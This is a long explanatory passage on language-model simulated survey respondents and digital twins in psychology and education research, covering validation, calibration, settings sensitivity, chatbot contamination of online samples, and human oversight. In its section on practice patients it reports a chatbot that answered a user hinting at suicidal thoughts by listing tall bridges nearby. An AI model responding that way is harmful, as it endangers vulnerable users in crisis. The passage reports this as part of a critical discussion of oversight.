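Refusals are the least convincing general explanation for the errors. Keough left out the question on self-harm in case the models refused to answer it, and Anthis and colleagues warn that rewording a prompt to avoid a refusal can change what the study measures. But O'Malley and *The Average Patient* both reported totals for the full nine-item questionnaire, so the models can't always have refused. Refusals also can't explain errors about maths lessons, which models have no reason to refuse to discuss.

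### Tests on current models

The studies most critical of simulation used the following models:

| Study | Models | Newest model dates from |
|---|---|---|
| Ciringione and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | 2024 |
| Schröder and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Centaur | 2024 |
| Peng and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 2025 |
| Franchino and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B | 2025 |
| Wu and Dreher | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 120B | 2025 |
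| Keough | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.7 | 2025 |

The broadest test of current models is about public opinion. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, asked 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, to estimate the share of a population that would choose each answer to a survey question. They express accuracy as a number of real people:

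r = V / G,

where G is the model's average squared error and V is the variance of one random person's answer. A model worth r respondents is as accurate, on average, as a poll of r random people.

On 961 questions from older surveys, small open models were about as accurate as a poll of 6 to 8 people, GPT-6 Astra as a poll of 21, and Claude Fable 5.2 as a poll of 23. On 250 questions from polls taken in October and November 2026, after the models' training, the equivalent poll sizes ranged from 7 to 49. Better models do reduce the error, but a poll of 23 people typically misses a 60–40 split by about ten percentage points, and a poll of 49 by about seven. Familiar surveys can also overstate a model's accuracy. Fable was as accurate as a poll of 345 people on the General Social Survey, whose results have been public for years, but only as accurate as polls of 13 to 79 people on the other six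 survey programmes.

The models also make the same mistakes. Combined, all 16 were worth 25 respondents on the older surveys, when they would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between two leading models is poor evidence that either is right. Bang and colleagues think that the models draw on largely the same public record and miss the same information. On this view, some facts about people aren't in the text yet, and a better model trained on the same text won't find them, which is a milder and more defensible version of the third premise.

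Models can estimate a population's opinions more easily than they can answer as its individual members. GPT-6 Astra forecast treatment effects well in Vivalt's research, but when Claude Opus 5.5 answered as Park and colleagues' participants based on demographics alone, its answers were still too similar and exaggerated the effects.

Nobody seems to have tested these newest models on the Trento word task, the reworded moral scenarios or Keough's 120 patient profiles. It is therefore unknown whether they still miss the link between exams and anxiety, or still produce no severely depressed patients.

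## Checking simulated answers against human data

To learn whether a current model still misses the link between exams and anxiety, a researcher has to put the same questions to students and compare the answers. How much a good match is worth then depends on what the researcher does with the simulation afterwards. Hullman and colleagues distinguish three strategies:

- Validate then simulate: show that a model matches people on one task, then use it without people on related tasks.
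- Simulate then validate: try many ideas on the model, then test the most promising ones on people.
- Calibrate: collect human and simulated answers for the same people, and use the difference between them to correct an estimate from a larger simulated sample.

Validating and then simulating is the most tempting strategy, because it promises the largest saving in human participants. It also has the weakest justification.

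### Why a match on one task doesn't carry over

Hullman and colleagues cite researchers who found that models reproduce the main results of trust games, in which one player hands over money in the hope of a return. The researchers argued that models could therefore help to study human trust more broadly. Generalising from one test in this way is less reliable for models than for people, because models frequently pass one test of a concept and fail another that any person who understood the concept would find easy. A person who can explain what a metaphor is, for example, can usually recognise one.

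Hullman and colleagues, drawing on work by the economist Jens Ludwig and others, set out two conditions for directly replacing human answers with simulated ones. One is that the test material, and the wider set of tasks it represents, must not appear in the model's training data. Otherwise a good score may show only that the model has seen the answers. Few developers of leading models publish their training data, so a researcher needs either an open model with documented data or questions written after the training ended. Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 studies, and only the one by Hewitt and colleagues compared a model's predictions with human forecasts on new material.

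The other condition is that the model's errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Even a very accurate simulation fails this condition if its errors differ from group to group. To confirm the condition for a new question, a researcher would need the human answers, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

Random sampling can partly solve the problem of memorised material. Suppose a university has a fixed list of 400 possible questions for its students. It picks 80 at random, puts them to real students, uses 40 to choose the best prompt and keeps the other 40 to measure the model's error. That error is a fair estimate for the rest of the list, though not for questions outside it. This holds even if the model has memorised some of the questions, because a random selection should contain about the same proportion of memorised ones. Hullman and colleagues describe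 a study by Manning and Horton that used this method with economic games.

### Using a simulation to choose what to test

Simulating answers before a human study is safer than replacing the study with them, because people still provide the final evidence. Hullman and colleagues imagine a researcher who thinks that mindfulness exercises make students more inclined to study by improving their self-control. The researcher could choose from many exercises and many ways to measure the result, but probably only a few combinations would show an effect.

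Suppose 10 of 100 designs would work on real students. If the simulation detects 80% of the real effects and wrongly shows an effect for 70% of the other designs, roughly as in Cui and colleagues' replications, 71 designs will pass, of which 8 would work. About 11% of the designs that pass would work, up from 10% of the original list.

Ranking the designs by predicted effect should help more, since models are much better at ordering effects than at identifying when there is no effect. But small effects are hard to rank, and many effects in psychology are small. Hullman and colleagues cite four simulated experiments in which the model got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller ones.

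They suggest that laboratories publish how they used simulations to choose designs, together with the human results, so that others can learn how far to trust such rankings. It would also make sense to test a few low-ranked designs picked at random, because testing only the top-ranked designs would not show how often simulations rank useful designs too low.

### Calibration with 200 students

Calibration doesn't require the simulation to be accurate. It measures the average error in a sample of real people and subtracts it. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the basic estimator for an average:

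estimate = (1/N) Σ f̃ⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ).

The first term is the average simulated answer, f̃, over a large sample of N people. The second is the average gap between the human answer Y and the simulated answer f in a smaller sample of n people with both answers.

In an invented example, a university wants to know its students' average maths anxiety. It picks 200 students at random, and they fill in a questionnaire. A model then simulates answers for those 200 students and 10,000 others, using the same kind of background information for everyone.

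| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Simulated answers of the 10,000 other students | 62.0 |
| Simulated answers of the 200 students | 61.5 |
| Human answers of the 200 students | 49.0 |

The estimate is 62.0 + (49.0 − 61.5) = 49.5. The correction removes the simulation's 12.5 points of excess anxiety. The simulation adds only half a point, because the other students' simulated scores are slightly higher than those of the 200, which suggests that the 200 are a little calmer than the student body as a whole.

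That hint is only worth following if the simulated scores really do rise and fall with the human ones. The improved version of the method therefore multiplies it by a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average of the others − simulated average of the 200).

With a very large simulated sample, the best weight, λ, is the correlation r between human and simulated scores, multiplied by the human standard deviation and divided by the simulated one. If r is 0.2 and the standard deviations are 13 and 6.5, λ is 0.4 and the estimate becomes 49.2. Using the full half-point at such a low correlation would be worse than ignoring the simulation, because the 200 students would then provide only about as much information as 190 students without it.

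With the best weight and many simulations, the human sample is worth

effective sample = n / (1 − r²).

| Correlation between human and simulated answers | What 200 students are worth | Margin of error for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no use of the simulation) | 200 | ±1.80 points |
| 0.15 (Peng and colleagues, demographics only) | 205 | ±1.78 |
| 0.20 (Peng and colleagues, digital twins) | 208 | ±1.77 |
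| 0.56 (the same twins on lack of control) | 291 | ±1.49 |
| 0.70 | 392 | ±1.29 |

The 392 falls to 385 with 10,000 simulated students instead of an unlimited number. The formula uses the correlation across people who answer the same question. The much higher figure of 0.85 from Hewitt and colleagues is a correlation across experiments, so using it here would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

At the typical correlation for digital twins, the university would gain the equivalent of eight students, but it would need detailed records of 10,000 people to do so. It could recruit eight more students instead. Real applications have done slightly better. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats human participants as the gold standard and simulated answers as extra information that may or may not help. Hullman and colleagues report that in its study of moral dilemmas, adding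 100,000 simulated decisions made 10,000 human ones as informative as at most 11,275. Another team, working with 100 human answers from large surveys, gained up to 14%. The gains are small partly because people's own answers are inconsistent, which limits how well any method can predict them.

Calibration can also make an estimate worse, because the researcher has to estimate the best weight from the same small human sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out when calibration helps. For scores that follow a bell curve, and with unlimited simulations, the correlation r between simulated and human scores must be greater than 1/√(n − 2), where n is the size of the human sample. With 200 students the threshold is only 0.07. It rises to 0.10 if the researcher estimates the weight on one half of the sample and applies it to the other, which avoids confidence intervals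 that are too narrow. With 20 students the threshold is 0.24, so calibrating with a typical set of digital twins would make the estimate worse. Studies that use clinical interviews are the most likely to have such small samples, because the interviews are expensive.

Mani and colleagues also point out that survey statisticians have long used equivalent estimators with ordinary statistical predictions. A fair test of a language model is therefore whether it predicts people's answers better than a simple regression on the same background facts. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes measuring this by how much human data a conventional algorithm would need to predict as well as the model. If that amount is data from 50 people and the university already has data from 200, it doesn't need the model.

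The method rests on several assumptions:

- The 200 students are a random sample of the population that the simulation covers, or the researcher knows how to reweight them. If only calm students volunteer, the calibrated average will be too low.
- The researcher simulates both groups with the same model, prompt and settings.
- Nobody has used the 200 students' answers to train the model or improve the prompt.
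- The human answers measure the right thing. If students play down their distress on the questionnaire, calibration will reproduce the understatement.
- The human sample is large enough to estimate the error reliably.

The same idea also applies to regression slopes and treatment effects. In *Using large language models*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) derive estimators for analyzing experiments. These estimators are unbiased even in small samples if the design meets stated conditions. Their free software package, *mixedsubjects* (2026), includes seven estimators and helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and simulated answers.

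### What calibration can't repair

A correct average does not show which students are distressed. Subtracting 12.5 points from every simulated score leaves the students in the same order, so a distressed student whose simulated score was among the lowest will still have one of the lowest.

The formula for the effective sample uses r², so the sign of the correlation doesn't affect it. A simulation that correlated with people's answers at −0.7, and so tended to portray anxious students as calm and calm students as anxious, would be as useful for calibration as one that correlated at 0.7. The weight λ would be negative, and the average would still come out right. But a counsellor who used that simulation to decide whom to call would contact the wrong students.

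Even a good simulation misclassifies many individuals. Suppose that 10% of students are distressed and that the simulation is as accurate as the invented screening test described earlier, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. By Chen and colleagues' formulas for yes-or-no outcomes, combining the simulation with clinical interviews of 200 students would estimate how common distress is about as precisely as 291 interviews alone. That would spare a university planning its counselling service many interviews. But the simulation would still miss one distressed student in five, and calibration can't identify which ones.

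### How much the settings matter

All this assumes that the researcher has already chosen a model, its temperature, the facts to include about each person, and whether to ask the questions one at a time or together. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins tested how much these choices change the result.

The human data came from 85 people who had completed two short scales. One measured how strongly they believed that people get what they deserve, and the other compared their gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. Cummins simulated all 85 people with 252 combinations of settings, using nine models. The two scores correlated at 0.26 among the real participants. In the simulations that produced a usable correlation, it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

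Small changes were enough to move it a long way. With GPT-3.5, extensive demographic information and one question at a time, changing only the temperature gave these results:

| Temperature | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated correlation | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.24 | −0.18 |

With only 85 people, the human correlation has a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins split the people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulated correlations typically differed from the human correlation by 0.26, so on this test an average simulation was nearly as good as a very small human sample. But sampling error can't explain how much the simulated correlations varied across settings. At temperature zero, where there is little randomness, they had a standard deviation of 0.37, while chance would produce about 0.11 in samples of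 this size.

No combination of settings could be recommended as the best, since those that ranked people more accurately tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the scales. In a second study, Cummins repeated one of Argyle and colleagues' best-known tests, in which a model predicts each of a person's survey answers from the others. Simulations were scored on how closely the strength of the links between answers matched the human pattern. The original simulation had scored 0.72. Across 66 new combinations, 13 of which failed to give a full set of results, scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The highest score came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full information about each person, settings that had performed poorly in the first study.

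Other research on temperature is just as inconsistent. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) reports that raising the temperature to between 1.12 and 1.20 brought the spread of simulated questionnaire answers closest to the human spread. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), the model's judgments hardly varied at any temperature from 0 to 2. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an experiment whose result the simulations struggled to reproduce at the default temperature but reproduced at a higher one. A researcher who knows the human result could therefore adjust the temperature until the simulation matches it, then report a successful replication.

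The main argument for fixing the settings in advance is that choosing them after seeing the results is a form of fitting, and some of the fit will be luck. When Cummins chose the best combination on half of the 85 people and tested it on the other half, its error rose from 0.003 to 0.381. With 500 people in the second study, the best combination carried over much better, scoring 0.877 on the half used to choose it and 0.804 on the other half. Searching for good settings is legitimate, but it takes a reasonably large human sample, and the final test needs data from people who were not included in the search.

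The danger is greater without human data, because nothing limits the choice of settings except what the researcher hopes to find. Depending on which of Cummins's 252 combinations a researcher chose, the results could support the claim that the two attitudes go together, are unrelated or conflict, and most of the settings would look reasonable in a published paper. Running another simulation also costs very little, so a researcher can try far more versions than would be possible with human participants.

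The plan should therefore record the exact prompt, the dated model version, the temperature, the number of runs, how refusals are handled and the measure of success. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) concludes that a simulated answer has to be read with the settings that produced it. Cummins also recommends listing the other reasonable settings beforehand and publishing the results for all of them, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on one choice.

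The plan should also specify the statistical analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents ran 4,392 analyses of the same human survey data on immigration and support for welfare, and some estimated effects were negative and others positive. Researchers who simulate respondents can choose how to generate the data as well as how to analyze it.

### Chatbot answers in the human sample

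Validation and calibration both rely on the human answers coming from people. Many researchers now recruit participants online, where some people ask a chatbot for help without saying so. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) describe three forms of the problem. Participants may use a chatbot to write or improve some answers, have an AI agent complete the whole study, or behave differently because they suspect that AI is involved.

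In a pilot study on the recruitment website Prolific, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. One answer included "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Copying or pasting doesn't prove that a participant used a chatbot, since they might have pasted the question into a translator. But Rilla and colleagues also cite a study in which up to 24% of participants used a language model after being asked not to.

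Suppose a share c of the supposedly human answers come from chatbots that answer just as the simulation does. Then

measured gap = (1 − c) × true gap.

In the maths anxiety example, the true gap is 12.5 points. If 1% of the answers came from chatbots, the university would measure a gap of 12.4 points, and its calibrated average would be 0.1 points too high. If 45% did, it would measure 6.9 points, and the average would be 5.6 points too high. The simulation would also appear much more accurate than it is, because many of the answers used as human data would themselves come from a model.

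The best evidence on how often online research participants use AI to complete studies comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the conversations to 712,930 study submissions. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study, it contributed to only 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over more than three years. 5% of the workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions.

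This evidence is more convincing than the pilot because Sehgal and colleagues could read the conversations instead of inferring chatbot use from copying. It also covers more than 127,000 studies, whereas the higher figures usually come from single tasks, some chosen because they invite chatbot use. The true rate could still be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services whose records the team didn't have, or lower, because weekly ChatGPT users may rely on chatbots more than the average worker does.

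The rate on other websites may be very different. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025, and used signs such as pasted text to identify suspicious answers. They suspected fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm these suspicions, and each group had only about 50 people, but the difference is too large to ignore when choosing where to recruit.

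Removing suspicious answers doesn't always change the results much. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) describes a survey in which removing 9 of 128 respondents changed the share choosing any given answer by at most about 3.5 percentage points. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online had noticed some from chatbots, and six of those 44 had kept them without any special treatment.

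Distress questionnaires are hard to protect from AI assistance because they consist of ratings. Prolific's chatbot detector doesn't check ratings, choices or other fixed answers. About half of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data involved answers of these kinds, and more than half involved help with a subjective answer, such as an attitude or preference. Researchers paid for nearly all of the assisted work, including all 60 submissions in which the instructions were known to forbid AI. Even a low rate of AI assistance could matter in a study of severe depression, where a few people determine the result.

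### A validation study for distress

To test whether digital twins miss distressed students, researchers can compare each twin's score with a clinician's independent judgment of the real student. Interviewing the students in person keeps chatbot answers out of the human data. The interview and the twin's answers should cover the same few weeks, because a student who was well in October may be distressed by January.

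The clinicians' judgments need checking as well. If two clinicians independently interview some of the same students and disagree about one in ten, researchers should not expect a twin to agree with either clinician about much more than nine in ten.

The researchers can use a first group of students to choose the prompt and the cut-off score. They then fix both, set the minimum sensitivity that the twins must reach, and test the method on new students. If the twins of 48 out of 60 distressed students score above the cut-off, the sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 88%. A university that required at least 75% couldn't yet say that the twins had passed, because the interval extends below 75%.

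The twins can have an acceptable overall sensitivity and still miss many distressed students in one group. Suppose the 60 distressed students are 48 women and 12 men, and the twins identify 43 of the women and 5 of the men. The overall sensitivity is 80%, but it is 90% for women and 42% for men. With only 12 men, the true figure for men could be from about 19% to 68%. To measure each group as precisely as the whole, the researchers would need about 60 distressed students in every group.

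If one student in ten is distressed, that means about 600 interviews per group. The researchers can reduce the number by giving a larger group a short questionnaire first, then interviewing everyone with a raised score and a random tenth of the rest. Each student from that tenth counts ten times in the results, so a single distressed student among them can noticeably shift the sensitivity. The researchers still can't leave out the low scorers, because distressed students who hide their symptoms on a questionnaire are among those a twin is most likely to miss.

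Each twin should answer several times, because a student whose twin scores 9 in one run and 11 in the next is flagged only by chance. The researchers should decide in advance whether to use a single run or an average, and report how many students would cross the cutoff between runs. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* describes the variation between runs of one model as noise around a single judgment, so extra runs don't add people to the study.

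Sensitivity depends on the model and its settings, as Lin found with depression raters, so each new version of a model needs a new test. The university can reuse the stored records and the clinicians' decisions, which makes a retest much cheaper than the original study.

The university should compare the old and new versions student by student, because the totals can match even when individual results differ. If each version finds 48 of the 60 distressed students but misses a different 12, the sensitivity is the same but 24 students have a different result. The university also has to keep the records private so that they don't end up in a later model's training data. If it keeps using the same students to choose between versions, it will gradually select the version that happens to suit those students, so it needs to interview new students from time to time.

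## Human supervision in research and teaching

Supervision means that a named, competent person reviews how others use simulated answers and has the power to overrule them. Even when a method has been validated, someone must be responsible for noticing when it doesn't work and for acting. Suppose the university's digital twins pass their validation study, and six months later the developer retires the model behind them. The supervisor has to notice the change, order a retest and stop counsellors from using the twins in the meantime. The statistical conditions that Hullman and colleagues set out can help a supervisor decide what to check, but they don't ensure that anyone does the checking.

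Supervision is of little use without validation data, because the supervisor can only judge whether simulated answers seem right, and they usually do.

### What survey researchers and journals require

In 2024, Eleanor Drage, who studies AI ethics at the University of Cambridge, told Scientific American that simulated research data needed guardrails and that "there seem to be none". Survey researchers have since written some. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), their main professional body in the United States, amended its rules in June 2026. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines participants as human beings, which excludes digital twins and other simulated respondents. Researchers who include simulated cases in a study of public opinion must label them, and they should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or a "survey". When they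 release results, they must also disclose:

- how they generated the simulated answers
- how many human responses they collected
- what else they used AI for
- at which steps a person checked the AI's output
- the limitations of the AI tools

AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) lists a new requirement that researchers explain how they created artificial samples. The code requires researchers to report human checks, but they can comply by stating that the information is unknown. It also sets no minimum amount of checking and doesn't require them to say who did it.

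In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, an AAPOR task force (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) calls simulated answers the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. It recommends that researchers state who is responsible for oversight, what form it takes and how they decided when to escalate a problem. Studies of sensitive groups, or studies whose errors would be hard to correct, may need comprehensive human review, while spot checks and periodic audits may be enough for less risky work. The task force also warns against relying on language models alone to judge other models' output, partly because models tend to favor text written by models. It lists the minimum effective amount of oversight as an open research question.

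Labels work only if people read them. 50+1 (2026), a website that collects polls, described a "poll" whose respondents were AI agents, a fact disclosed only at the bottom of the release. In August 2026, AAPOR (2026) condemned an organisation that had admitted making up polls as a "social experiment". At least one news outlet, some polling websites and a political candidate had already shared the figures. AAPOR did not attribute the fake polls to AI, but unlabelled simulated results could spread in the same way.

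Journals can reject papers as well as require authors to label their use of AI. Psychological Science (2026), a leading journal in the field, requires authors to disclose any use of AI and leaves editors and reviewers to decide whether it was appropriate. Authors who study language models to learn about people must explain specifically how the model helps us understand people. The journal won't consider a paper whose main rationale is that AI might be informative. It refers authors to *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* and to Cummins's work on how settings change simulated results.

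The journal also checks that the authors' analysis scripts, run on the authors' data, reproduce the published numbers. This is a good test of the arithmetic but not of a simulation. Cummins obtained both negative and positive correlations by changing the settings, and any of them would pass if the authors had saved its data. A stricter special-issue call on the Psychological Science website asks for a fully reproducible pipeline and excludes closed commercial models wherever a language model is part of the technical workflow. If a simulation counts as such a workflow, this would rule out much of the research on simulated respondents, which used OpenAI's GPT models.

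General guidance for psychologists is less specific. The American Psychological Association was still revising its ethics code in August 2026, when the programme for its *Ethics Committee Presents* included a session on the draft. *Principles for Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Psychology* (2026), to which psychologists from several countries contributed, begins with ethics and transparency, followed by professional competence. The European Commission's non-binding *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) hold researchers responsible for whatever they produce with AI, and suggest reporting the tool's name, version and date and, where relevant, the prompts and outputs. Neither AAPOR's code nor Psychological Science's guidelines set a minimum accuracy that a simulation must reach before use.

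### Why ethics committees may never see a simulation

A research ethics committee exists to protect the people who take part in a study, and nobody can harm a simulated student. CenterWatch's *Key Ways AI is Impacting IRB Review* reports that these committees have no federal regulations specific to AI in the United States, and that many AI projects may be exempt from review because the researchers use only anonymised data or don't interact with anyone.

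Universities have added AI to their procedures without changing this basic purpose. Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) collects details about AI in research on human subjects and leaves the expectations for review unchanged. A tip sheet from the University of Wisconsin-La Crosse covers AI tools that process people's data, interact with participants or do part of the researcher's job. A study that uses only invented personas doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, though the tip sheet does mention research that tests an AI tool on potentially identifiable private data.

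Ethical review can discourage researchers from checking a simulation against real students' records, because the check may need approval while skipping it may not. The ethics committee would then review only the more careful study. Its remit also excludes some of the people a simulation can harm, because they aren't research participants. For example, students could lose counselling appointments if a university cuts the service because simulated students seem content.

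Digital twins of real people require personal data. The European Commission's guidelines advise researchers not to give other people's personal data to an external AI system without consent, though the guidelines acknowledge that there can be other lawful grounds.

### Can teachers notice what a simulation misses?

Ciringione and colleagues conclude from their maths anxiety study that teachers "remain irreplaceable agents" in adapting lessons to individual students, because current language models can't perceive students' anxiety. They want teacher training to emphasise formative assessment (low-stakes checks during a course) and specific feedback, so that teachers can spot early signs of maths anxiety. They also want psychology students to learn that AI can simulate emotional processes without reproducing them.

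The recommendation for psychology students is easy to accept because some of them will work in schools and clinics where companies offer such tools, and they need to be able to ask what a tool was validated on. The claim about teachers needs more evidence than the study provides. The study tested no teachers, and GPT-4o's failure to represent anxiety doesn't show that a lecturer with 150 students would notice it. Teachers can also contribute to the problem, since Ciringione and colleagues cite research in which female teachers' own maths anxiety reinforced gender stereotypes in girls.

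In *Accuracy of Teachers in Identifying Elementary School Students Who Report At-Risk Levels of Anxiety and Depression*, Cunningham and Suldo (2014) asked 26 American teachers to name the pupils they thought were anxious or depressed, then compared the names with questionnaires from 238 pupils. The teachers identified about half of the pupils with raised depression scores and 41% of those with raised anxiety scores. These percentages are rough, because few of the 238 pupils can have had raised scores, and the standard was the pupils' own answers, not a clinician's diagnosis. But they give no reason to assume that a teacher's presence keeps distress from being missed.

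A teacher who misses more than half of the anxious pupils can still be useful alongside another check. If a questionnaire misses 20% of them and a teacher misses 59%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the share that both miss is

0.20 × 0.59 ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

If the teacher notices only pupils whom the questionnaire has already flagged, the share stays at 20%. The true share is probably somewhere in between, because a pupil who hides distress on a form may also hide it in class.

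The better argument for teachers is that they can act on what they notice. A teacher who sees that a student has stopped coming to class can ask why, and ask again a week later. A simulation of that student has no information about anything that has happened since someone wrote the prompt.

### School guidance and the EU AI Act

Official guidance on AI in schools mostly concerns tools that pupils use. In January 2025, for example, England's Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI products, which include alerting a supervising adult when a pupil may have disclosed a safeguarding problem. This kind of supervision doesn't apply when a researcher questions simulated pupils.

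Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines from the same month interpret the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. A school therefore can't use cameras to detect anxious expressions, but the ban wouldn't stop it from using a program that looks for anxiety in pupils' essays.

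The Act also classes educational systems as high-risk if they decide on admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should receive, or monitor tests for cheating. An institution that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so an institution should check which date is in force.

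Neither set of rules is aimed at simulated students. A simulated group doesn't reveal any real person's emotions, and nobody's admission or marks depend on it directly. A digital twin of a named student is closer to what the rules cover. The ban on inferring emotions would probably not apply to a twin built from questionnaire answers, since those answers aren't biometric. But if the university used the twin to decide which courses the student could take, the system could count as high-risk.

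### Practice patients and real disclosures

Trainee counsellors who practise on a simulated patient need someone to review their sessions, because the patient won't complain about poor treatment. In the trial by Louie and colleagues, trainees who practised without feedback became less empathetic, and nothing in the exercise would have alerted them to it. The other group received feedback from software. Rothschild and colleagues' warning applies here too, because a model used to rate a conversation with another model may overlook what both get wrong. A clinical supervisor could read a few transcripts from each trainee, including some that the software rated highly, and check whether the trainee's manner changes over time.

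The supervisor also needs a plan in case a trainee describes their own distress to the simulated patient, because a model told to play a patient might stay in the role. The training provider should tell trainees who reads the conversations and how quickly, and give them a way to reach a person.

More people disclose distress to ordinary chatbots, which usually have no supervisor. In *Psychiatry's Blind Spot*, a commentary published in June 2026, Vinh, Goodman and Sherrill point out that these users may have no clinician overseeing the exchange and no live safety monitoring if the chatbot misses a crisis. They cite an evaluation in which a user hinted at suicidal thoughts and the AI responded by listing tall bridges nearby. The first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI had positive results, but under controlled conditions.

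Vinh and colleagues suggest that chatbots people may use for emotional support should detect and escalate signs of a crisis, make their purpose clear, and keep secure records. They also want developers to stress-test these systems with scenarios involving suicidality and psychosis. Their commentary shows that a danger exists, but they don't estimate how often chatbots miss a crisis. If developers ran the stress tests on simulated users, passing would be a poor reason to do without a person on call, because Keough's simulated patients included almost no severe cases.

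### When the supervisor agrees with the machine

Appointing a supervisor achieves little if that person accepts whatever the computer produces, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
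|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but even the expert radiologists were wrong more than half of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Reading scans isn't the same as judging distress, so teachers may defer more or less than the radiologists did. The radiologists could also check the suggestion against the scan, whereas a lecturer who receives a stress score from a simulated class has nothing to compare it with unless someone has also asked real students.

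Rothschild and colleagues describe a related risk in questionnaire design, where non-experts may treat a model's feedback as authoritative. A competent supervisor therefore needs to know both what the simulation was tested on and what distress looks like in students. Few people know both, so the job may need two people.

The supervisor also needs independent information, and should get it before seeing any automated scores. If teachers first write down which students worry them, their mistakes stay largely separate from the computer's. Otherwise, their judgments may just repeat the scores.

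Institutions are more likely to skimp on time than on any other requirement. In the earlier screening example, the university flagged 170 of 1,000 students and missed 20 of the 100 who were distressed. Having a counsellor review only the 170 saves time and can remove false positives, but it can't find any of the 20 and can add to them. If the counsellor wrongly dismisses one in ten of the 80 distressed students who were flagged, the number missed rises from 20 to 28.

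To find the others, someone has to talk to students the test didn't flag. At 15 minutes each, talking to all 830 would take more than 200 hours. A random sample of 100 would take 25 hours and find two or three distressed students on average. Only those few would be helped directly, but the university would learn that the test is missing people. If the university can't spare 25 hours for this, it isn't supervising the test, even if its policy says it will.

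### Redesigning an exam from simulated stress scores

Suppose a university asks 1,000 simulated students to rate how stressful oral and written exams are, from 1 to 5. Oral exams average 3.8 and written exams 2.9, so a committee proposes abolishing oral exams. There might be no outside body that would check this decision, because the simulated students aren't participants, the university isn't publishing a paper, and the simulation doesn't assess any individual. The university has to organise the checks itself.

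| Who | What they check | What should stop the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher who ran the simulation | Whether the gap survives other reasonable prompts, models and settings | The gap disappears or reverses |
| A statistician from outside the project | Whether real students report a similar gap | Real students show little or no gap |
| The lecturers | Whether a written exam tests what the course is meant to teach | Students no longer have to show an essential skill |
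| The counselling and disability services | Who would be worse off | The change harms a group that the average hides |
| Student representatives | What makes the exam stressful | The cause is something else, such as short notice |
| The dean | Whether all these checks have happened | Any of them is missing |

The lecturers, counsellors and student representatives should record their views before they see the simulated scores. The student representatives may save a good deal of work by explaining why students dread an exam. If students dread oral exams because they have to answer in front of their classmates, the university can keep the exam but hold it in private.

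If the plan still looks sensible, the statistician can randomly assign 200 volunteers to an oral or a written practice exam and ask them how stressful it was. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error for the gap between the group averages is about ±0.28. Simulated effects have often been at least twice as large as human ones, so the real gap may be 0.45 or less, rather than the simulated 0.9. The trial would probably detect a gap of 0.45 but miss one of 0.2, and the dean would have to decide whether such a small benefit justifies the disruption.

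Written exams could lower average stress while making some students more stressed. If stress fell by half a point for 90 students in every 100 and rose by two points for the other ten, the average would still fall by 0.25 points. The ten might include students with dyslexia, who could need extra time or the option of an oral exam. The counselling and disability services should see the individual answers, with the students' consent, and offer help to anyone who reports severe distress.

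The dean should put the decision in writing, name someone to monitor the new exam, and set a date after the first term to review real students' marks and stress. That person needs the authority to bring back the oral exam.
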